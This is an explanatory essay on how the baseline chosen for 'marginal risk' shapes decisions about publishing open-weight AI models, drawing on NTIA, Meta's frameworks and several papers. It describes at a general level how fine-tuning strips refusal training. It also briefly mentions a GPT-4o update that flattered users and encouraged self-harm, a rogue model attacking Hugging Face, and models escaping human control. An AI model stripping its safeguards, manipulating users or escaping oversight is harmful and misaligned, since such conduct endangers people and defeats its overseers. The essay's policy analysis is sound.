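# Existing open models as the baseline for judging the risk of a new open-weight release

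## What marginal risk means and how the baseline changes it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and training code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or by sending requests from their own software.

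Developers and governments deciding whether a new open-weight model is too dangerous to publish often compare it with the models people can already download. They reason that a model that helps criminals no more than existing ones do will not make the world noticeably worse, even if it is dangerous on its own. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds compared with a stated starting point, called the baseline. Much of the argument about open weights is about which baseline to use, because the same model can look alarming against one and harmless against another.

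### What publication does to safeguards

Developers use safeguards to try to stop a model from helping with serious harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and some filter dangerous material out of the training data. The developer of a closed model can also screen prompts and answers with separate programs, watch accounts for signs of abuse and cut off offenders. Most of these safeguards are lost when the weights are published, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the screening programs off, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

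Refusal training is part of the weights, so users download it with the model, but they can remove it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. An attacker can get these examples from the safety-trained model itself by prompting it in the right way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. It cites thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable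 safeguards. Once one competent team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, users without the skill to do it themselves can download that version.

Filtering the training data holds up better, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, describes filtering as ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

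An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch. A hosting site can delete a model, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove copies people have already saved.

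### The definition

The account of marginal risk on which much later work draws comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask what additional risk society runs because of open models relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". Their definition is in words. In symbols, let S be the set of tools already available, m the new model, and R the risk that goes with a given set of tools, for instance the expected number of deaths a year from one kind of attack. The marginal risk of m is then

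R(S with m) − R(S).

Absolute risk is the first term alone, R(S with m), which is all the risk there is after the release, whoever contributed to it.

The difference is zero if m duplicates something in S. It can also be negative, because a model that defenders use to find and repair weaknesses may lower the risk of an attack. For an open-weight release, m has to mean the model in the most dangerous form an attacker could give it. Tse and colleagues ask developers of open-weight models to assess what a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning, whereas a closed model's developer may assess the system as deployed. The open models in S need the same treatment, because a tester who strips the safeguards from only the new model will overstate what it adds.

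Why work with a difference at all, if total risk is what people finally care about? The main reason is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data behind, whereas a comparison can mean something even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. A simple breakdown shows how. Write the risk of one kind of attack as N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tools at hand, and H the harm from a success. For a biological attack nobody has a good figure for N or H. But if the release leaves both unchanged, the marginal risk is

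N × (p with m − p without m) × H,

and a tester can find out whether the bracket is positive, by setting the same tasks with and without the new model, while knowing nothing about N or H.

This gives the direction of the change and its size relative to other changes of the same kind, but calculating the number of additional victims still requires N and H. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says analysts must state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. N may also change, since a model that makes an attack look easy may lead more people to try.

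### What can serve as the baseline

The formula leaves S open, and analysts have filled it in at least six ways.

One baseline leaves out modern AI altogether. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each parameter of a scenario as if nobody used language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and has a domain expert review the scenario. It then estimates the parameters again with language models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea to scenarios such as ransomware against small firms, comparing a world in which AI gives attackers no significant benefit with one in which all attackers make full use of it. The method suits harms that existed before AI, but scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have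 no earlier rate to start from.

A second possible baseline is web search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that studies of uplift, the improvement a tool makes in a person's ability to complete a harmful task, have typically compared a model's help with what people can find online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the information needed for a biological attack. Amazon's safety policy of February 2025 also lists internet search as one example of the "existing tools" that a model would have to exceed. Those tools could include other AI models, so it is unclear which comparison Amazon intends.

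Some baselines include AI models but fix the list at a particular date. Williams and colleagues give the example of the models available in 2023. The marginal risk of a 2026 model would then include all the risk it adds to the 2023 level, no matter how many similar models other companies had published in between. A developer can also use its own previous model as the baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one. This shows what changed between the two versions, but does little to establish whether the earlier version was an acceptable baseline.

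Closed models are a more contested baseline. Tse and colleagues would set the scrutiny of an open release by comparing it with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standardised evaluation, and one well below would get lighter measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If attackers can get past closed models' safeguards, a closed baseline will therefore usually make a new open model look less risky than an open baseline would. Analysts need evidence on whether attackers can do so. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, and ask analysts to examine how well the safeguards on hosted models work in practice, since those sometimes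 fail too.

The last candidate baseline is the set of open models that anyone can already download. Microsoft's February 2025 framework measures a new model's uplift over a group of tools that includes "currently available open-weights models". OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) discussed marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights. Unlike the fixed baselines, this existing-model baseline moves, because each release joins the set against which the next developer measures. Some authors call it a post-AI baseline and reserve "pre-AI" for a world without modern models.

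People who agree to count existing models may still disagree about which ones to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether a company should include its own systems or only those of its competitors, and whether it should count models it expects competitors to release later. If companies count expected releases, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

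### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the best existing open model, and 4.5% with a new model that its developer wants to publish. There is also a better closed model, and an attacker who gets around its safeguards succeeds 5% of the time.

| What the baseline contains | Success before the release | Success after the release | Added by the new model |
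|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| The best existing open model | 4% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| The closed model, safeguards bypassed | 5% | 5% | nothing |

The last row shows zero, not the minus half a point you would get by subtracting the two models' scores, because an attacker who has the better model keeps using it. This assumes that attackers know about the better model, can get it, and gain nothing from using both together. If any of these assumptions is false, the new model adds some risk.

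Over a thousand attempts, the model adds 35 successes in the first row, five in the second, and none in the third. In a press release, a developer could accurately describe the risk as four and a half times that of having no AI, one eighth higher than that of what is already available, or no higher at all. None of these comparisons shows whether a success rate of 4.5% or 5% is tolerable, which is the question about absolute risk.

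The choice of baseline also affects how hard marginal risk is to measure. An experimenter needs about 340 attempts in each group to distinguish a success rate of 4.5% from one of 1% at the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), but about 25,500 in each group to distinguish 4.5% from 4%. A difference is generally easier to estimate than a total, but this advantage shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the new model. A small study that finds "no significant difference" from the best existing open model may therefore have had too few attempts to detect one.

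Because an open release is permanent, its marginal risk can rise after the decision to release. If the closed model's developer fixes the weakness a month later, the closed model no longer helps the attacker. The success rate would then fall back to 4% without the open release, but with it the rate stays at 4.5%. The release added nothing to the rate on the day of the decision, but it now accounts for half a percentage point that nobody can reverse. A closed model with weak safeguards is therefore a poor baseline for an irreversible release unless there is reason to think the weakness will last. An existing open model avoids this problem because it will remain available whatever its developer does.

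### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

An analyst needs more than the probability of success. Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step framework based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Analysts apply the framework to one kind of misuse at a time.

The analyst first identifies the threat: who the attackers are (a lone hacker or a state agency, for example), what resources they have and how exactly they would use the model. The second step is to assess the existing risk, meaning the harm that already occurs without open models. The third is to assess the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (criminal penalties). The fourth is to look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst may find that a model repeats biological facts that are on Wikipedia, or that it writes phishing emails which existing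 filters catch as readily as those written by people. The analyst may also find a new risk for which defences are lacking. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including with the help of open models. In the sixth, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as a forecast of how much the model will cost to run in two years.

In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", Kapoor and colleagues analyse two cases and reach very different conclusions. The first is the automated search for weaknesses in software. Attackers had tools for this long before language models, including fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it breaks. Defenders use the same tools and have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models,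 and judged the marginal risk low. They made that judgment in February 2024, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Casper and colleagues report that developers of closed models have since described their systems as approaching critical risk thresholds, so anyone who wants to rely on the judgment today would have to redo the analysis.

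The second case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People were already making such images with photo-editing software, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 of them depicting women. Open image models let users fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill, who could then run it on a laptop or even a phone. Real people were harmed this way. The paper concludes that the marginal risk is considerable and that good defences are hard to find.

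The second case includes the assumption that people will go on misusing the image models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards. This bears directly on the choice of baseline. The framework's second step considers risk in the absence of open models, so it assesses open models as a class, and that class had done clear harm. If S contains the existing image models instead, another model of the same ability adds rather little risk. The class was dangerous because released models cannot be taken back, but under this baseline that same fact is a reason to judge the new model less risky. The framework permits this substitution because it allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But the existing-model baseline is an adaptation of the method, and a finding of low marginal risk under one version does not carry over to the other.

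Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies, one each on spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They judged six of the seven incomplete and scored the first four as offering no evidence of marginal risk. In their view, the studies may be sound on their own terms, but do not by themselves show that open models raised the risk to society. A missing comparison does not show that the risk was low, either. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework cannot settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

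Agreement on the concept of marginal risk has since improved more than its use in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to evaluate openness. The report's 2026 edition calls marginal risk complex to estimate and dependent on context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines and apply marginal risk inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. Tse and colleagues state that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, but they cite the January 2025 report for this, so their statement is weak evidence about evaluations done in 2026.

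There is at least one clear exception. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with named existing models on tests of biological and cyber ability. The results bear on p in the formula above, and only to the extent that the tests resemble an attack.

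## The case for comparing a release with open models already available

The usual defence of the existing-model baseline starts from the general rule that you should judge an action by the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if you don't. A developer deciding whether to publish a finished model cannot withdraw the open models that other companies have already published. Any harm people do with those models will happen either way, so it should not count for or against the decision.

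If an open model that is already available helps a novice plan an attack as well as a new model would, withholding the new model makes nobody safer, because the novice can use the old one. Honest users, meanwhile, lose the new model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes what such users gain from open weights. Hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sending records to its developer. Academics and small firms can study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and security teams can build defensive tools on them. In July 2026, Hugging Face said it had needed a Chinese open model to defend itself against an attack because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

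Withholding a model that only duplicates the capabilities of an existing one may also be a poor use of effort. If a model that nobody can recall already offers dangerous help, governments can hinder misuse of every model by controlling the sale of laboratory materials, and companies can do so by improving their email filters. NTIA tells officials to consider, for each risk, whether such measures would work better than restricting weights.

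The weakest step is the claim about benefits. If an equally good open model exists, honest users can download it too, as Hugging Face did, so withholding the duplicate does them little harm. A defender of the release has to show that the new model offers honest users something the old one lacks without offering it to attackers as well. This is sometimes plausible, since a hospital may have rules against using a Chinese model or may need a more permissive licence, and neither is likely to matter to a criminal. But a model that runs on a cheaper computer is useful to honest users and criminals alike, and a criminal who runs it at home leaves no record with a cloud company. Equal test scores therefore don't establish that two models carry equal risks or equal benefits.

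### NTIA's three comparisons

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of that department, collected 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. The order limited the report to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make weapons.

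NTIA defines marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technologies, and it defines marginal benefits in the same way. A risk or benefit has to pass three comparisons to count:

- **Closed models.** It must be different in size when the weights are widely available. Harm that people can do just as easily with a closed model is not marginal.
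- **Other technology.** It must be greater than what people can get from non-AI tools, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
- **Open models already released.** It must come from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already out.

NTIA included released models in its comparison because nobody can "un-release" weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet public. It says the comparison matters most when a government is considering restricting weights. An agency that only wants to fund research or regulate materials does not need to make the comparison.

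Since a risk has to pass all three comparisons, the strongest alternative sets the baseline. In the invented example above, the new model improved on the best open model by half a point but did not improve on the closed model with its safeguards bypassed, so NTIA would not count this as a marginal risk. NTIA did not know how often attackers could bypass such safeguards. It called for research on how bypassing a closed model's safeguards compares with altering an open model for someone trying to make a weapon.

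NTIA wants the risks of open and closed models managed alike. It makes the comparison to avoid rules for open models that are unduly stricter than the rules for systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model", so a developer cannot properly cite the report to justify releasing a dangerous duplicate.

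### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and leaving them alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because it thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA said no model at the time, open or closed, gave any advantage over information on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear.

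Regardless of this evidence, restrictions would also make it harder for outsiders to study advanced models and might push investment into more permissive countries. The risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models kept publishing them. A ban would also cut off research that could show whether a ban was needed. NTIA also rejected the hands-off policy, because it would leave the government less able to understand or prepare for new risks.

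NTIA acknowledges that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so monitoring may produce the evidence for restricting a model only after its release, which can't be undone. It proposes testing the leading closed models, on the assumption that open models will reach the same level later. It calls this delay the "policymaking runway", which ends for a given capability once an open model has it.

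Public comments collected in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gave different estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking, since an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. If the gap is now less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, officials have less than a year to test a closed model, agree on a response and bring it into force before an open model catches up. In 2024 NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open models and respond effectively.

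### What evidence would justify a restriction

NTIA would have the government consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. For each risk, officials would choose measurable indicators in advance, set a threshold for each indicator, and list possible responses. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction on weights, because restrictions would burden developers and users.

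An appendix gives an example about weapons that uses two indicators. The first is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The second is where that person could get the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and the supplier was lightly regulated, they would do nothing. If an average adult could make it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the only response listed is to restrict models.

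NTIA offered these thresholds to illustrate the method, not for actual use. But neither indicator compares the new model with others. Officials who filled in the grid would learn what people could do with a new model, and would then have to find out separately whether an existing open model already let them do it. NTIA says the future model should present "substantially greater" marginal risks than existing ones, but doesn't specify how much greater. Its finding about weapons can't be carried over to later models, because it described the models of July 2024, and NTIA warned that the report offered relatively little insight into future releases.

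The recommendations were advice to the president and put no duty on developers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025, six months after the report appeared. By July 2026 politicians were again discussing controls. Members of Congress had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after a rogue OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. As CNA describes them, neither proposal rested on a finding that the marginal risk of open weights had crossed one of NTIA's thresholds.

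### How Meta's test changed

Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models when NTIA asked for comments, supported the marginal approach. In a passage NTIA quotes, Meta said analysts should compare open models with "preexisting technologies" and closed models, but did not mention open models that are already available.

The tests Meta published for Llama 3 in July 2024 used internet access without a language model as the baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a study in which volunteers planned a simulated chemical or biological attack, some with the model and the web and others with only the web. A separate study of hacking used the same baseline. Meta reported no significant uplift in either study, and neither gave the control group a rival open model.

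Web search is a harder baseline for a developer to meet than existing open models. If a new model does not help attackers who already have the web, it also will not help attackers who have both the web and an older open model, unless the two models are more useful together than apart. Meta therefore did not need to compare Llama 3 with existing open models to defend its release, provided that its studies were large enough to detect an effect that mattered. A developer needs that comparison when a new model does help attackers more than web search does, because the remaining defence is that other open models do so too.

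Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, took existing models into account more directly. It listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Meta committed to reducing any significant uplift before an external release, and to stopping development if it could not reduce the risk and the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe.

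Meta has since defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome. It is hard to call a new model essential if an attacker could use another available model instead, so the test involves a comparison with existing models. The framework's scope also involved one, because Meta applied it only to models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models then in existence.

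A separate "net new" test determines which outcomes Meta tracks. As now worded, the test covers an outcome if it cannot currently be achieved at the scale, by the kind of attacker or for the cost in question with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Excluding AI fixes the baseline at, in effect, a world without modern models. If existing AI counted as a tool, Meta could stop tracking an outcome as soon as any company published a model that made it possible.

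Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document on 7 April 2026. The main question now is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if another would have worked as well. The 2025 wording remains in one part of the definition of critical risk, for cases where the danger cannot be reduced in the planned deployment. The framework now also covers a model that equals one Meta has previously judged able to contribute substantially if left without safeguards, so matching an existing dangerous model no longer exempts a new one.

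At the same time, Meta softened the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under the 2025 framework, its response to a critical risk was "Stop" and to a high risk "Do not release". It may now continue in both cases if safeguards bring the risk back to moderate. This condition is hard for an open release to meet, because Meta says it will consider attackers who can train the model further, and will itself train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the worst case. Since fine-tuning easily removes refusals, a model that crosses the high threshold would probably have to stay closed, even if an equally dangerous one were already public.

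The document can also be read less strictly. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A model that only duplicated existing ones would show no uplift in such a study, so if Meta used the result to decide whether a model contributes substantially, it would be using existing models as the baseline. For cyberattacks, however, the threat scenarios refer to what would be feasible without frontier AI. Meta also evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and promises to publish the results as context. It does not say which comparison prevails when a model is dangerous compared with a world without AI but no more dangerous than its rivals.

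On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, the first open release after the change. The model has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single personal computer. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model against the standards in its own safety framework for open-weight releases. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reports that Meta also compared it with two models of similar size, Gemma4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. That comparison covered general performance on tasks such as coding and tool use, so it doesn't directly measure how much any of the three models would help someone make a weapon.

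Glimmer is also a fairly easy case. Meta's framework covers any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Glimmer almost certainly used far fewer, so the framework is more likely to apply because of the model's dangerous capabilities. If those are below the high threshold, Meta can publish the model without mentioning its rivals. Releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's latest foundation model, would be a better test. Mark Zuckerberg promised on the day of Glimmer's release that Meta would publish them soon, according to the Indian Express.

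### The July 2026 letter

Some companies have applied the same reasoning to national policy. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter initially had 25 signatories, including venture capital firms and foundations, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

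Most of the letter is about competition and innovation, but it also warns that restrictions would drive innovation overseas and send more users to Chinese AI systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). This warning is relevant to the baseline because American law cannot withdraw models that Chinese developers have published. On this argument, a ban would reduce the risk only to the extent that American open models were more dangerous than the Chinese ones still available. The letter also says that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail", which is a reason to include them in the baseline.

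The argument is weaker for a general ban than for a single release. A developer about to publish a duplicate can point to an existing model and test it. A ban would last for years, so its opponents have to predict that foreign developers will keep publishing models as capable as the American ones the ban prevents. They may well be right. The warning that users will switch to foreign models also concerns customers in general, and a business's switch to a Chinese model is weak evidence of what a criminal would do.

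### When any of several models would be enough

A test like "uniquely enable" has a logical flaw. Suppose two companies publish equally capable open models, A and B, and an attack succeeds 1% of the time with neither model and 4% of the time with either or both. If someone carries out the attack with A, it would have been just as likely to succeed without A, because the attacker could have used B. The same reasoning applies if the attacker uses B. Each company can truthfully say that its model made no difference, even though the two models together quadrupled the success rate.

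Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it affects any test that removes one cause while leaving an equivalent one in place. How much it distorts the comparison here depends on which models the analyst includes in the baseline.

| What each model is compared with | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A world that already contains the other model | nothing | nothing |
| Models already published, if A comes out first | 3 points | nothing |
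| Models already published, if both come out on the same day | 3 points | 3 points |

The best reply for defenders of the existing-model baseline is to count only models that are irrevocably public when the developer decides. Whichever company publishes first is then responsible for the full three-point increase. If the companies plan to publish on the same day, neither may count the other's model, and both fail the test. The figures in the last row add up to six points when the real increase is three, so their sum would overstate the total harm, but each figure correctly shows the increase that company would cause by publishing alone. B passes only if A is already out, and the zero is then accurate because, if the models really are interchangeable, withholding B would not prevent any attacks.

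Releasing A still adds successful attacks even if its developer is fairly sure that a competitor will publish B. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly, and A's developer thinks there is an 80% chance that B will come out in six months. If B does, releasing A now adds 15 successful attacks during those six months. If B doesn't, it adds 30 in the first year. The expected number is 18 (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30), and there will be more in later years if B never comes out.

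If this reply is right, only the first release matters. Even if A's developer is careless or tests badly, B's developer and everyone after can justify releasing their models too. A government is better placed than either company because it can assess A and B together, before both are out, and see the full three points. NTIA's plan to monitor closed models for early warning would help only if officials acted on the warnings before the first equivalent open model appeared.

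Courts have faced the same puzzle when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burnt down alone. Many American courts ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage, so that neither party can avoid liability by blaming the other. Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" resembles that solution, and under it both A and B would count as dangerous. But the courts were assigning blame for damage already done. Someone deciding whether to publish B also wants to know whether withholding it would protect anyone, and they can't tell that from the fact that B could be a material factor in an attack.

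## The case for a fixed baseline or an absolute limit

The developer of model B may fairly conclude that publishing a duplicate of A does no harm. But the people an attack would hurt bear the absolute risk, R(S with m) in the earlier notation, however small each company's share of it. A rule based only on the risk each release adds can allow every release and still lead to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

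Critics want to bring the total back in, and there are two ways to do it. One is a fixed baseline, which later releases do not move. If S₀ is the set of tools available on some chosen date, the developer of a new model reports

R(S with m) − R(S₀).

The other is an absolute limit, a ceiling on R(S with m) itself.

A fixed baseline and an absolute limit are equivalent as long as the baseline risk, R(S₀), stays constant. If that risk is 1%, a rule that allows a rise of two points is the same as a ceiling of 3%. The two approaches differ mainly in what a regulator has to justify. To set an absolute limit, it must decide how much total risk is tolerable, whereas with a fixed baseline it can start from the risk people were already living with and decide how much more to allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, for instance, usually recommends thresholds on the increase in risk that AI causes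 when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. For a danger that only AI creates, the increase and the total are the same.

In the invented example above, the new open model raised an attack's success rate from 4% to 4.5%. A developer that allows an increase of up to one percentage point would publish the model. A developer with a ceiling of 3% could not, but the existing model had already exceeded that ceiling, and withholding the new one would leave the rate at 4%. The ceiling therefore correctly shows that the total risk is too high, but not that the latest release should be stopped. Tse and colleagues, who recommend comparison with existing tools, accept that this method is also incomplete, because a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm the model could do later.

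### Alaga and Chen on pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025), a workshop paper, gives the fullest statement of the concern about total risk. It contrasts the pre-AI and post-AI baselines introduced earlier. Its example of a pre-AI baseline is the technology of 2023. This is a little loose, since ChatGPT was already in wide use by then, but what matters is that the date stays fixed.

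If the post-AI baseline is defined by the most dangerous model available rather than a typical one, a single reckless release changes the comparison for every other developer.

Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety policies that AI developers have adopted and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Meta's "net new" test, for example, has been described in conflicting ways. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, described the test as covering outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, "including other frontier models". Meta's current wording excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. Either Meta changed the test or the Forum misread it. So an outsider who reads that a model adds no significant risk can't tell whether the developer compared it with a search engine or with a rival's dangerous model.

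Alaga and Chen argue that under post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the combined risk from AI development becomes unacceptable. Their argument is about what such baselines permit, so it would hold even if total risk had hardly risen so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* draws on their paper to add that the rise might go undetected. If each developer publishes only a difference from a moving baseline, nobody publishes the total. Someone could in principle add up the differences, but only if every developer named the models in its baseline and measured risk on the same scale.

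The paper recommends that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more transparent about the factors that determine risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first two would make aggregate risk easier to add up, and a developer could adopt both while continuing to use existing models as its baseline. The third is much more demanding, because somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable and no single developer can lower the aggregate by more than its own contribution. In the invented example, the company with the 4.5% model can lower the risk by at most half a percentage point. Getting back to 3% would take other measures, such as tighter control of materials or better defences, which are mostly up to governments.

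### "Marginal risk is BS"

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who was on the founding team of the UK's AI Security Institute, rejects the concept more bluntly. In his blog post *Marginal risk is BS*, also published on the forum LessWrong, he calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems (Krueger, 2026). The post covers advanced AI development in general, open or closed, and some of its arguments apply to open weights better than others.

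Krueger begins with laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Suppose your laboratory has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and you learn that another laboratory is just as careless. He says this obviously doesn't make your conduct acceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

But the second laboratory is also unacceptable under a correct calculation of marginal risk. If the leaks are independent, one laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two together have about a 21% chance. The second adds about ten percentage points, nearly as much as the first. Calling that increase small because the other laboratory is equally dangerous would be a miscalculation.

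Some AI risks do add up in this way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and note that a second such model could double the probability. They also expect accidents, such as bad medical advice, to increase with the number of people using risky models. A duplicate model may add little to the risk of misuse, however, because people who want to misuse it can already use the original.

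Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people in biosecurity sometimes accept the marginal argument. If several laboratories already work with a virus, they may consider the risk added by one more to be relatively low compared with the risk from work on a new pathogen. But that research is strictly regulated, so a laboratory can't decide for itself that the risk it adds is small enough.

Krueger's second objection is moral. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but doubts many people would accept it from someone putting everyone's lives at risk. He hedges less in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a commentary for Fortune, where he accuses Anthropic of abandoning a commitment not to release potentially catastrophic systems because others were racing ahead, and suggests prosecuting developers for endangerment.

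A defender of the existing-model baseline would answer that this is a factual claim, not an excuse: withholding the model would save nobody. Even if that is true, whether it is enough to justify release depends on whether a developer has a duty only to avoid making things worse or also to avoid taking part in the harm.

Williams and colleagues describe a case similar to that of the two fires. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. In some jurisdictions, courts would impose the wider duty and hold each company liable, even though its precautions alone would have changed nothing. But if four of the five had taken precautions, the worker would have been exposed at only one mine, which on the example's assumptions might well have saved him.

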